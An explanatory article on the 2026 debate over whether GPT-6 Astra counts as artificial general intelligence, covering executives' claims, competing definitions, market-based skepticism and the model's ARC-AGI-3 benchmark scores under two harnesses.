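# Has artificial general intelligence already arrived? The "AGI era" debate, effective altruists and financial-market skeptics

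## What was claimed in September 2026, and the positions in dispute

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks. Researchers have not agreed on a more precise definition or a test for it, but several AI companies have made it their goal, including OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released a new model, GPT-6 Astra, and its president and co-founder, Greg Brockman, told reporters that in his own view the company had achieved AGI. Three days later, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia said much the same, more bluntly. Others think AGI is still a few years away or much further off, and some think such announcements serve mainly to raise share prices.

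### The September statements

Brockman closed the press briefing by saying, "Welcome to the AGI era." According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. On whether people would later date AGI's arrival to Astra, he said, "I think it might be about this model." Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, reported that he had once expected AGI to come in one big moment but now thought it had come in bits and pieces. He singled out Astra's ability to use a computer, working through spreadsheets, forms and websites much as a person at a desk does.

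Reporters also asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI. The question was partly legal, because an earlier agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft had made AGI a contractual trigger. Brockman answered that it no longer was one. M.G. Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* quotes The New Stack's account of the exchange, in which Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Android Authority quotes him as saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there."

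Some of the coverage did not distinguish the man's view from the company's. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, attributed to OpenAI the view that Astra likely marks the start of AGI. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* points out that the company made no such formal claim in its launch materials, which described the model's abilities and test scores.

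Brockman said more in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, which he recorded before the launch and which came out the day after it. He says that "in some ways" the world is in the AGI era now, and that most people's threshold falls somewhere around the previous model, Astra or the next one. OpenAI had at first imagined a point in time that everyone would recognise, but it "hasn't played out like that at all", and AGI has become "this blurry thing". That is candid, but it makes the claim very hard to check, because little could count against it if the threshold may be any of three models and each listener decides which. Brockman's view had also changed quickly. R&D World reported that in the spring of 2026 he described himself as "70 to 80% there" and expected AGI within the next couple of years.

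Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote without qualification on X on Sunday 6 September that "AGI has arrived", and congratulated OpenAI. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that he was replying to the head of Crusoe, which built OpenAI's data centre campus in Abilene, Texas. The Crusoe head had called the town "the birthplace of AGI". Huang noted that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips and that 400,000 more were on the way. Nvidia had also invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. Huang did not define AGI. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* records that Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the current approach to AI, replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Huang's financial interest doesn't make him wrong, but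 he gave no reasons, so the post adds only his authority to the evidence, and his interest weakens that authority.

On 1 September, just before the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called AGI "a very poorly defined" term and an "irrelevant marketing term" on the podcast episode Sources' *Sam Altman on OpenAI's next model and the AI backlash*. But in the same conversation, as quoted by Information Age, he also said that AGI was "sort of" here, or "close, at least", and that many people would look at current models and say so. He denied that a declaration would have any significance. Yet he used the term himself at a preview of Astra for important customers, where he predicted that the model would invent new things that mattered and called that "a very AGI-like thing", according to Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026).

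Similar declarations had been accumulating for nine months. In December 2025 Altman proposed on another podcast that everyone agree AGI "kinda went whooshing by", and added "okay, fine, we built AGIs", according to Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims 'AGI' might have already "whooshed by"*. In March 2026 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Huang how long it would be before an AI system could start, grow and run a technology company worth more than a billion dollars. "I think it's now," Huang said. "I think we've achieved AGI." The rest of his answer makes the claim much narrower. He was describing an app that becomes popular briefly, makes money and then shuts down, and he put the odds of 100,000 such AI agents building Nvidia at "zero percent", according to Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang*. In May the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen told Joe Rogan that AI had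 crossed the line about three months earlier, and that the leading models were now "as smart as a person", according to TechRadar's *'We crossed that about 3 months ago'*.

These claims differ on when AGI arrived and what counts as AGI, so they aren't repeated confirmations of one finding. Altman says it had arrived by December 2025, Andreessen says it arrived around February 2026, and Brockman thinks people may come to date it to Astra. A short-lived viral app is a much lower bar than Andreessen's, which was that AI nearly always gives him better answers than the experts he can reach.

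### Here, soon, or far off

People in the field call an estimate of when AGI will arrive a "timeline". A careful timeline spreads probability over many years, but newspapers usually report a single date. Public positions in late 2026 fall roughly into three groups.

Huang holds that AGI is already here, and so, speaking for himself, does Brockman.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, is the best-known proponent of the view that AGI will come within a few years. "It's soon," he said in an October 2026 interview summarised in Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, putting the date at 2028 or 2029. As recently as December 2025 he had said five to ten years. Hassabis also acknowledged that he chose some of his urgent language to make governments and the public take the technology more seriously, so people who discount Huang's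 words because of his motive should probably discount Hassabis's a little too, though their motives differ. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, has held this view for longer. Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* cites his remarks from January 2025, when he expected AI "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks" within two to three years.

Hassabis and Brockman disagree partly because they apply different standards for AGI, so two people using those standards could agree on everything Astra can and can't do and still disagree about whether it qualifies. Hassabis means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and in April he listed what he thought was still missing: learning continuously from experience, better memory, and reasoning that doesn't break down on simple things. In the spring Brockman called the technology "very jagged" and said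 that it still struggled with some basic tasks that people manage, but he doesn't think this settles whether it is AGI.

The view that AGI is decades away is harder to attribute to a named person. The closest example is Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, who co-wrote a 2023 analysis arguing from financial markets that investors do not expect transformative AI for decades. That is a claim about investors' expectations, not a direct forecast. Halperin is sure that AGI has not arrived, but he told Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, that he expects the next five years to be something like "the dot-com boom, but twice as fast and twice as hard".

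A larger group says "not yet" and leaves the date open. Marcus, who gives no date, argues that large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, are "deeply flawed imitators" and that society has placed a trillion-dollar bet on the mistaken premise that AGI is close. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he would eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. That view is compatible with expecting AGI in 2029.

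### Arrival and transformation

Halperin's analysis was about transformative AI, which means AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution. This definition depends only on AI's effects, whereas AGI is defined by how a system compares with a human mind. The answer to "Has AGI arrived?" can therefore differ from the answer to "Has AI transformed the world?"

In December, Altman said that OpenAI had built AGI but that it "didn't change the world that much", or not yet. Huang made a similar point to Fridman. He said that computers became superhuman at reading medical scans around 2020, and that people had predicted radiologists would disappear. Instead, by his account, the number of radiologists grew, because hospitals could study more scans and treat more patients, and because reading scans was only one part of the job. Whether or not his figures are right, a machine can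 surpass a person at a task long before it disrupts the work around it, or without ever doing so.

Conversely, an AI system might fail some of Walsh's tests for eight-year-olds and still change a great deal, for instance by doing the research that produces stronger AI, which could then do the same. This is usually called recursive self-improvement. OpenAI said that earlier models had played a significant role in supervising Astra's training. Siegler thought the AGI announcement flippant but considered that kind of work "arguably far more important" than any declaration.

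The distinction matters because evidence about one claim may not bear on the other. A high score on a reasoning test may be some evidence that Astra matches a human mind, but very weak evidence that the economy is about to grow at 10% a year. Likewise, slow growth does not refute Brockman's claim.

Effective altruists care more about AI's effects than about whether it is called AGI. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good. It took shape around 2010, largely among philosophers and donors who wanted to compare charities by how much each dollar achieved, and much of it now works on the risks of advanced AI. Timelines affect which causes its members prioritize. If AI powerful enough to cause a catastrophe is three years away, there is little time to make it safe, and money and careers should probably go there first. If it is forty years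 away, there is a stronger case for spending the next dollar on malaria nets or other causes.

### Two kinds of market skeptic

Much of the remaining dispute is about money and depends on how companies sell shares. A company's valuation is what it is worth at the price investors pay for its shares, so if a fund pays $1 billion for 1% of a company, the valuation is $100 billion. While a company is private, its valuation depends on what a fairly small number of buyers believe about its future. An initial public offering (IPO), or listing, is a company's first sale of shares to the general public. Before an IPO in the United States, the company must file a prospectus, on Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission, describing its finances and the risks to its business. Investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus, so its wording matters more than the closing line of a press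 briefing. OpenAI was valued at more than $852 billion at the time of the Astra launch, Information Age reported, and both it and Anthropic were preparing IPOs.

One group of skeptics says that talk of AGI props up share prices. Walsh agrees with Altman that AGI is an irrelevant marketing term, but adds that it is "not so meaningless to OpenAI", which he thinks needs to "achieve" it to keep raising funds. Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. Siegler, more resigned, says that nobody could ever agree on a definition, so AGI has become a marketing term and OpenAI may as well use it as one.

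The motive is plain enough, at least in Huang's case. It is less clear that OpenAI acted on it as a company. OpenAI left the term "AGI" out of the launch posts on its official account. Two days earlier, its chief executive had said on a podcast that declaring AGI would mean nothing, despite having as much reason as anyone to promote it before a listing. A motive for making a claim also tells us little about whether the claim is true, so Huang could be right even if he wanted to sell chips.

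Halperin bases his skepticism instead on what market prices imply about investors' beliefs. He mainly uses the real interest rate, the return on lending after inflation. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, and firms that expect large profits want to borrow and invest, so an approaching boom should push the rate up. His rule of thumb, as Roytburg reports it, is that each extra percentage point of growth adds about a percentage point to real rates, so an economy on its way to growing at 10% a year should have real rates near 10%. Real rates were far below that in September 2026, and Halperin infers that investors did not expect such growth. His inference depends on the efficient-market hypothesis, the claim that market prices already reflect the information available to investors.

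These two arguments make opposite assumptions about investors, though people often group them as "the market view". Walsh's complaint holds only if investors will pay more for a company because its president has said "AGI", while Halperin's argument holds only if they are well informed and hard to fool. Someone could accept both by saying that buyers of AI shares are judging badly and investors in the much larger government bond market are judging well, but they would have to explain why one market deserves more trust than the other. Halperin has at least the start of an explanation. He told Roytburg that share prices "reflect many different things": competition between OpenAI and Anthropic could hold down both companies' profits even if the technology does everything its makers hope for, and higher interest rates would reduce what a company's future profits are worth today.

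## Arguments from definition: does a system like today's count as AGI?

Huang gave no reasons for announcing that AGI had arrived, but four academics had published reasons for the same claim seven months earlier. In February 2026, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, published a Comment in *Nature* titled "Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear". They wrote before OpenAI released Astra, and they argue from how people ordinarily judge intelligence.

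### One standard for people and machines

Erika Johnson summarised the argument for the authors' university, and Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes much of it for an audience of philosophers. It comes down to four steps:

1. People have general intelligence.
2. No person is perfect or can do everything, so general intelligence can't require perfection or universal mastery. It requires breadth, meaning ability in many domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance within them.
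3. People judge one another's intelligence by what others say and do, without looking inside their heads, and they should judge machines in the same way.
4. Today's large language models show at least as much breadth and depth as anyone asks of a person.

If all four hold, today's models have general intelligence.

The evidence for the fourth step comes in three tiers. The lowest is the Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950 to test whether a machine can pass for a person in a text conversation. In March 2025, other researchers at the same university found that judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they correctly identified the actual humans. The second tier, expert performance, requires gold medals at academic olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent practical and creative reasoning. The top tier requires revolutionary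 scientific breakthroughs, which very few people ever make. Chen and colleagues argue that the leading models of early 2026 had reached the first two tiers, and that this is already more evidence than anyone requires before considering another person generally intelligent.

Kenny Easwaran, one of the philosophers who commented on Daily Nous, thinks the first step of the argument is the important one. The paper mentions the view that general intelligence does not exist even in humans, sets it aside as too far from most discussion of AI, and supposes that Turing would have done the same. Easwaran isn't convinced, because Turing had an exact notion of universality for computing machines and may never have extended it to intelligence. But this is mainly a worry about the word "general". Even if Easwaran is right, one can still compare machines with people task by task, as most definitions of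 AGI do.

### What the critics dispute

Most of the objections Chen and colleagues discuss are that language models lack something, and the usual answer is to point to a person or an imaginable being who lacks it too. Models have no bodies, but people would call an alien intelligent even if it spoke to them only by radio, and physical disability did not diminish Stephen Hawking's intelligence. Models make things up, but people also confidently state false memories. Models need far more data than a child does, but a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a single year. Models seldom act unless asked, but the Oracle of Delphi also waited for questions.

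These are good answers to anyone who thinks that such a defect rules out intelligence altogether, but they are weaker as a defence of the claim that AGI is here. Daniel Story noticed that the authors start from a common definition of AGI, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, and later call it anthropocentric to expect the tasks that involve a body. But the definition was already anthropocentric, and a disembodied alien could be brilliant without meeting it. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) makes the related complaint that the authors slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI".

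There are many things that almost everybody can do, such as remembering what a colleague explained last month. A system that can't do them has a different sort of gap from a person who never learned calculus. Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the effective altruist careers charity 80,000 Hours, collected examples in early 2026 in *Do we already have AGI?* He wrote that the models of the time were worse than almost all humans at managing anything that took more than a couple of days, at learning from experience beyond about a week's worth of context, and at knowing how confident to be. He also listed simple web navigation, where Astra has since improved a good deal. The other gaps are harder to excuse by pointing out that nobody can do everything.

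Will Conner objects that general intelligence plausibly requires agency, in the sense of forming new goals in new situations and pursuing them adaptively. He points out that the Oracle of Delphi is an illustration of the opposite view, not an argument for it. That seems right, but Conner doesn't argue for his own condition either, and he says he is no expert.

Tim Maudlin disputes the third step. A large enough look-up table, with a sensible reply stored for every possible input, could in principle pass any test conducted by keyboard, yet nobody would call it intelligent. So behaviour alone can't show whether a system is intelligent. Maudlin adds that it is reasonable, not biased, to treat an answer from an unaided human as better evidence of intelligence than the same answer from a machine that engineers built.

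The example does show that a system can behave intelligently without being intelligent. It is much less relevant to language models, which can answer questions that nobody has asked before and so cannot just be retrieving stored replies. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) proposes a measure that gives a look-up table and an algorithm different scores even when their outputs match. Maudlin's point also does not apply to definitions based only on what a system can do. A look-up table that outperformed people at most economically valuable work would count as AGI under OpenAI's charter, even if it had no intelligence.

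*Nature* also published a short reply. In a longer version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that AGI originally meant robust and flexible competence in a wide range of environments, including unfamiliar ones. They say Chen and colleagues have replaced this with good scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing AI systems. Their best evidence is a study in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. The final ratings often agreed, but where the evidence was limited or mixed, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models gave confident ratings even when the input described the matter as uncertain.

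That result also weakens the Comment's reply to the objection that models make things up. People misremember too, but as one Daily Nous reader put it, a philosophy professor can usually tell you which topics they are unsure about. The lack of warning was a bigger problem with the models than the number of errors.

Other parts of the reply have become less convincing. Quattrociocchi and colleagues played down AI proofs of open mathematical problems, arguing that they recombined existing techniques and that some of the problems were open only because they were obscure. AI systems have since settled far more prominent problems.

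### Earlier and looser versions

In 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and Peter Norvig, a computer scientist at Stanford, made an earlier version of this argument about much weaker systems. They wrote in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* that the chatbots of the day had already achieved the most important parts of AGI. They listed five kinds of generality: the topics a model can discuss, the tasks it can do, the media it can handle (text, images, sound), the languages it knows, and "instructability", its ability to pick up a new task from a description or a few examples in the prompt. They particularly emphasized the last, because it lets a model do things its designers never thought of.

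They compared these models to ENIAC, the 1945 machine now regarded as the first general-purpose electronic computer, although it was slow and unreliable by later standards. They also distinguished two kinds of criticism. An empirical critic says that a method won't work, and is wrong if a model passes a good test. A prescriptive critic says that a system must also work in a particular way, however well it does on the test. They replied that if the test isn't enough, somebody should write a better one. Maudlin's criticism is prescriptive, and his look-up table is a reason to doubt that any test of outputs would be enough.

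Agüera y Arcas has not changed his mind. In September 2026 he told Musser, "We got AGI when we started to have language" (*AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*). He treats generality and level of ability as separate dimensions, so a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general though barely articulate. This position is consistent, but it doesn't support Brockman, because it implies that AGI arrived years before Astra. It also removes most of the reason to care whether a system is AGI, since such a system can still make simple arithmetic mistakes, as the models of 2023 did.

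Two other pioneers of AGI research told Musser that today's systems fall short. Joscha Bach thinks a truly intelligent system would learn and reason much better than people do after reading far less, a standard no human meets. Ben Goertzel, who had been using Astra, found that it worked faster than he did but did nothing he couldn't do himself, and that it lacked a creative spark.

The venture capital firm Sequoia Capital offers the loosest definition. Its January 2026 essay, *2026: This is AGI*, defines AGI as "the ability to figure things out". By its account, a system needs knowledge, which comes from training on large amounts of text; the ability to reason over it, which arrived with OpenAI's o1 model in late 2024; and the ability to work step by step towards an answer, which coding agents had recently acquired. The essay describes an agent that gets a vague request to find a recruit,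 discovers that job titles don't show who is good, turns to conference talks and social media instead, and drafts an email to one candidate after 31 minutes.

Sequoia openly says, "We are investors." Its essay urges founders to build companies on such agents, and Sequoia makes money when companies like that grow. The definition is also flawed because it doesn't specify which things a system must figure out, how reliably, or over what length of time, so almost nothing could show that a capable chatbot fails it. The essay itself says that agents could probably work reliably for only about 30 minutes.

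### What the main definitions require

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Toner, a former OpenAI board member, quotes this alongside a different standard from the company, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". Todd takes the charter to mean that an employer would rather hire the AI than a person for almost any job.

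Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objects that the charter contains a value judgement. She told Information Age that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward, so the same machine might qualify as AGI in one economy and not in another. The standard can also become harder to meet, because if machines take over a kind of work and its price collapses, a larger share of the remaining economic value may lie in work they still can't do.

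Google DeepMind's definition, which Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues published in 2023, grades a system on its performance and its breadth, which is either narrow or general. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) lists five performance levels above "no AI": Emerging (about equal to an unskilled human), Competent (at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults), Expert (the 90th), Virtuoso (the 99th) and Superhuman (better than everyone). AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, is a narrow Virtuoso. ChatGPT was "Emerging AGI". A "Competent AGI" must perform at least as well as the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks. According to Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, DeepMind matches this level with most earlier ideas of AGI.

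The scheme defines performance much more clearly than breadth. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel criticised it for treating generality as all or nothing, and proposed five degrees of generality instead. In March 2026, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, proposed testing systems against people on ten cognitive faculties, because there was still "no clear framework for measuring progress" towards AGI. DeepMind launched a public competition to build the tests, which Burnell and Kelly announced in *Measuring progress toward AGI* (2026).

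*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the most exact definition. It defines AGI as AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. To make this measurable, the paper uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed over about a century by studying which test scores rise and fall together. It takes ten broad abilities from the theory, worth 10 points each, and divides each into narrower abilities with their own points. Visual processing, for example, has 4 points for perception, 3 for generating images and video, 2 for visual reasoning and 1 for scanning a complex scene. GPT-5 earned 2, 2, 0 and 0 on these, for a total of 4 out of 10. A system's overall score is the sum of its points across all ten abilities, and a score of 100 means AGI.

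| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The zeros for memory storage mean that neither model could keep what it learned from one session to the next. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025), one of whom co-wrote the definition, call this the one gap that needs a real breakthrough and expect ordinary engineering to close the others. A model can appear to remember by keeping a lot of text in its context window, but they call this a "contortion" that won't work over weeks or months.

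Critics have challenged how the overall score is calculated. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that a plain average lets strength in one ability hide a complete lack of another. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that can't retain anything new should be called generally intelligent, whatever it scores elsewhere. If the ten scores were multiplied instead of added, GPT-5 would get zero. These are good reasons not to read 57% as "a bit over halfway to AGI". They don't affect whether a system counts as AGI, because a score of 100% requires full marks in every ability under either method.

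On their project page, Hendrycks and colleagues list scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. In early 2026, Todd guessed that GPT-5.4 would score higher, especially on memory, if it ran inside a good harness, the software that controls what information a model receives, what it retains and what actions it can take. He doubted it would reach full marks.

The definition of transformative AI comes from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. In Todd's paraphrase, the AI only has to be capable of causing change on the scale of the industrial revolution, so a system superb at scientific research but poor at most other jobs could qualify. Todd says the drawback is that people can't use the definition to identify transformative systems in advance.

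### GPT-6 Astra under each definition

Most verdicts on whether Astra counts as AGI depend on two facts. In a test of unfamiliar puzzle games, it wrote its own software tools partway through to solve them, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that it needed fewer actions than the human baseline to carry out its solutions. But according to Forrester, a research and advisory firm, Astra loses what it has learned when a run ends, and its best result needed a harness that OpenAI had built to improve its memory.

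| Definition | Is Astra AGI? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth and depth as in people (*Nature* Comment) | Yes | Weaker models already qualified |
| Generality at any level of skill | Yes, like the chatbots of 2023 | No human level to reach |
| Ability to figure things out | Yes | No stated threshold |
| DeepMind's "Competent AGI" | Arguable | What share of tasks needs lasting memory |
| Full marks in ten abilities | Almost certainly not | Lasting memory alone is worth 10 points |
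| OpenAI's charter | No if physical work counts, unproven if not | Evidence from workplaces |
| Karnofsky's transformative AI (a test of impact) | Not shown | Effects on society |

The verdict changes most sharply between DeepMind's definition and the ten-ability score. If Astra earned full marks for everything except storing new memories, and no marks for that, it would score 90 and fail the ten-ability test. It could still meet DeepMind's standard, which requires only *most* cognitive tasks. That would depend on how much skilled work relies on what people learned on the job months ago, and nobody has published a rating of Astra that would settle this.

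Forrester does call Astra "competent AGI", but not in DeepMind's sense. Forrester's criteria, written in August 2025, require a system to act effectively within a specific domain under close supervision. Breadth is central to DeepMind's scheme, so the two verdicts have little in common beyond the word "competent". Still, Forrester deserves credit for writing its criteria down a year before the model came out, which neither Brockman nor Huang did.

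The definition in OpenAI's own charter is one of the harder ones for Brockman to satisfy. Plumbing, nursing and construction are economically valuable work, and Astra can't do them. If the charter covers only work at a computer, whether Astra qualifies depends on how well it does whole jobs without supervision, and a strong score in puzzle games is weak evidence about that.

Aguilera Briones did a similar exercise with evidence from 2024 and 2025, testing the claim that AI was AGI because it beat a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. Only the definitions based on task performance supported the claim. Those based on DeepMind's levels, on the ten abilities and on efficient learning of new skills did not, and the economic definitions gave no clear answer. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone and says that others need to repeat it. One verdict already looks out of date, even though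 the definition hasn't changed, because it relied on low 2025 scores on an earlier set of puzzles from the same series that Astra has now done well on. Information Age reported that ARC Prize, after testing Astra, said it was not claiming the model is AGI.

### Is the term too vague to be true or false?

The verdict changes so much from one definition to the next that "Astra is AGI" may be neither true nor false. Altman's complaint that AGI is "very poorly defined" suggests this, and Rebecca Johnson makes the point more carefully. She told Information Age that AGI "has a philosophy-of-science problem masquerading as a benchmark problem". A high benchmark score shows that a system is good at that test. To conclude that the system is AGI, researchers would need to agree on what AGI is and how the test tracks it, and they agree on neither. The intuitive definition, "smarter than humans", doesn't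 specify which humans, at which tasks, or with which tools.

The standard reply is that vague terms still have clear cases. Nobody can say how many hairs a man must lose to be bald, but some men are plainly bald. Chen and colleagues accept that general intelligence has no "bright line" and that any exact threshold is arbitrary, but they argue that humans clearly have it and pocket calculators clearly don't.

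This means the word can still be meaningful, but it does little to settle whether Astra counts as AGI, because Astra is not a clear case. Toner compares AGI to a fuzzy cloud. When it was far away, people could point at it and be understood, and the differences between their definitions hardly mattered. Today's systems are inside the cloud, past some people's definitions and well short of others'.

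On supervaluationism, a well-known account in the philosophy of language, a vague sentence is true only if it is true on every reasonable way of making it precise, and false only if it is false on all of them. "A chess program is AGI" is then false, and "Astra is more general than a chess program" is true. "Astra is AGI" is neither true nor false, unless someone can show that either the stricter or the looser definitions are unreasonable. The two sides in *Nature* were in effect arguing about whether anyone can show this.

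Rebecca Johnson doesn't believe that Astra has achieved AGI, because there is no stable definition to judge it by. This goes further than her argument allows, since the lack of a definition makes it just as hard to show that Astra hasn't achieved AGI.

Aguilera Briones doubts that further progress will settle the matter, because "intelligence" is partly a term of praise and people disagree about what deserves it. Whoever defines AGI therefore also determines when its arrival can be announced. This matters in practice when a contract depends on the term, as OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft once did.

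Some writers would rather stop using the term. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which Hendrycks co-wrote seven months before his own definition appeared, says there is "no clear finish line" for AGI and that policy should look at particular dangerous abilities, such as expert-level virology or highly sophisticated cyberattacks. An AI system could threaten national security and still not be AGI because it can't fold clothes. Todd worries that if people hear that AGI has arrived and see that little has changed, they may not take warnings about stronger systems seriously. He and Toner suggest naming milestones instead, and both lists include AI that can do all of AI research without human help.

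## Evidence from tests: puzzles, mathematics and computer tasks

On the day OpenAI released Astra, Brockman posted on X that "arc-agi-3 is now saturated", meaning the model had scored about as high as that test allows. Much of the excitement over Astra came from this one result, but the model also scored 62.7% on the same test.

### Learning a game without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small video games that come with no instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation, which François Chollet and Mike Knoop co-founded, released it in March 2026. Chollet argued in 2019 that intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and that the skills a system already has are a poor guide to its intelligence. The foundation therefore defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

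The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes games in which the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell, but has to work out what the keys do, which object they control and what counts as winning. The first level is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine rules from earlier ones. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar pictures so that players could rely only on very basic knowledge, such as the fact that objects persist and bounce off each other. The games are turn-based, so reflexes don't matter. The foundation keeps 110 of the 135 games private to make it harder for companies to train models on them.

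The score depends on how many moves the AI needs compared with people. For each level it completes:

level score = (moves in the human baseline ÷ moves the AI made)²

An AI that takes 100 moves where the baseline is 10 therefore earns 1%, and one that takes twice the baseline earns 25%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the fifth has five times the weight of the first, so an AI that matches people on the first four but never finishes the last gets 10/15, or about 67%. An AI that beats the human baseline on a level earns a small bonus, but its score for a game cannot exceed 100%. The overall result is the average across games. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that only moves count, so a model can think for any length of time between them without lowering its score.

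To set the baseline, the foundation paid members of the public to play at a test centre in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. Its claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two people solved each one, and a typical person might well fail some. The baseline for each level is the median number of moves among only the players who completed it. Both choices make the human standard stricter than "as good as the average person".

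When the test came out, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. A later OpenAI model, GPT-5.5, scored 0.43%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

### Why Astra has two scores

ARC Prize ran Astra in two harnesses. In the Standard harness, which works the same way for every company's models, Astra kept only the notes it chose to write down from one request to the next. In the Provider Adapter harness, it kept its hidden reasoning between requests, and the software condensed histories that grew too long, a technique called compaction. ARC Prize also varied how much reasoning Astra did before each move.

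| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

When Astra had access to its earlier reasoning, it scored almost perfectly at every effort level. Without that access, it scored more than 35 points lower, even at maximum effort. This suggests that Astra could work out the rules in both cases and that its main problem in the Standard harness was losing track of what it had worked out.

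The Next Web's headline *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* goes too far. The same model played in both harnesses, and the adapter uses general features that OpenAI offers for any long task. The harnesses that worried the foundation at launch, by contrast, were built around particular games. One of these raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and left it at 0% on another.

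OpenAI had complained about the test conditions before Astra came out. In July, its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) showed an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, finishing all six levels of a game. No leading model had got past the first level of that game on the official leaderboard. The two settings were retained reasoning and compaction. OpenAI wanted a better score, but the complaint seems fair, because human players don't have to forget what they were thinking after every move.

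ARC Prize now publishes both scores, though it still believes that a future AGI should solve the games in the Standard harness. The 99.9% score is more relevant to the narrower question of whether Astra can learn an unfamiliar game as efficiently as people do. It doesn't show that Astra has lasting memory, because keeping a train of thought through one game is much easier than remembering a lesson months later.

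With the adapter and at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many per level on average. It developed a shorthand in its notes for the positions of objects, the rules and its plans. It also wrote small programs to solve the games, but only in a separate experiment that let it run code. The human players had no such help, so ARC Prize treats those results as the combined work of the model and its tools. The 99.9% run cost about $340 a game, while the foundation paid its human testers around $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

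The jump from under 1% to 99.9% in six months may also partly reflect practice on similar games. The foundation warned at launch that a company could train a model on many such games, and it thought something similar had happened, perhaps by accident, with its earlier puzzles. Google's Gemini 3 had used the colour code of those puzzles in its reasoning although the prompt hadn't mentioned it. The private games are deliberately different from the public ones, which makes practice less useful, but ARC Prize's post on Astra doesn't discuss whether OpenAI trained the model on similar games. If it did, the score partly measures practice and is weaker evidence that Astra learns new things quickly.

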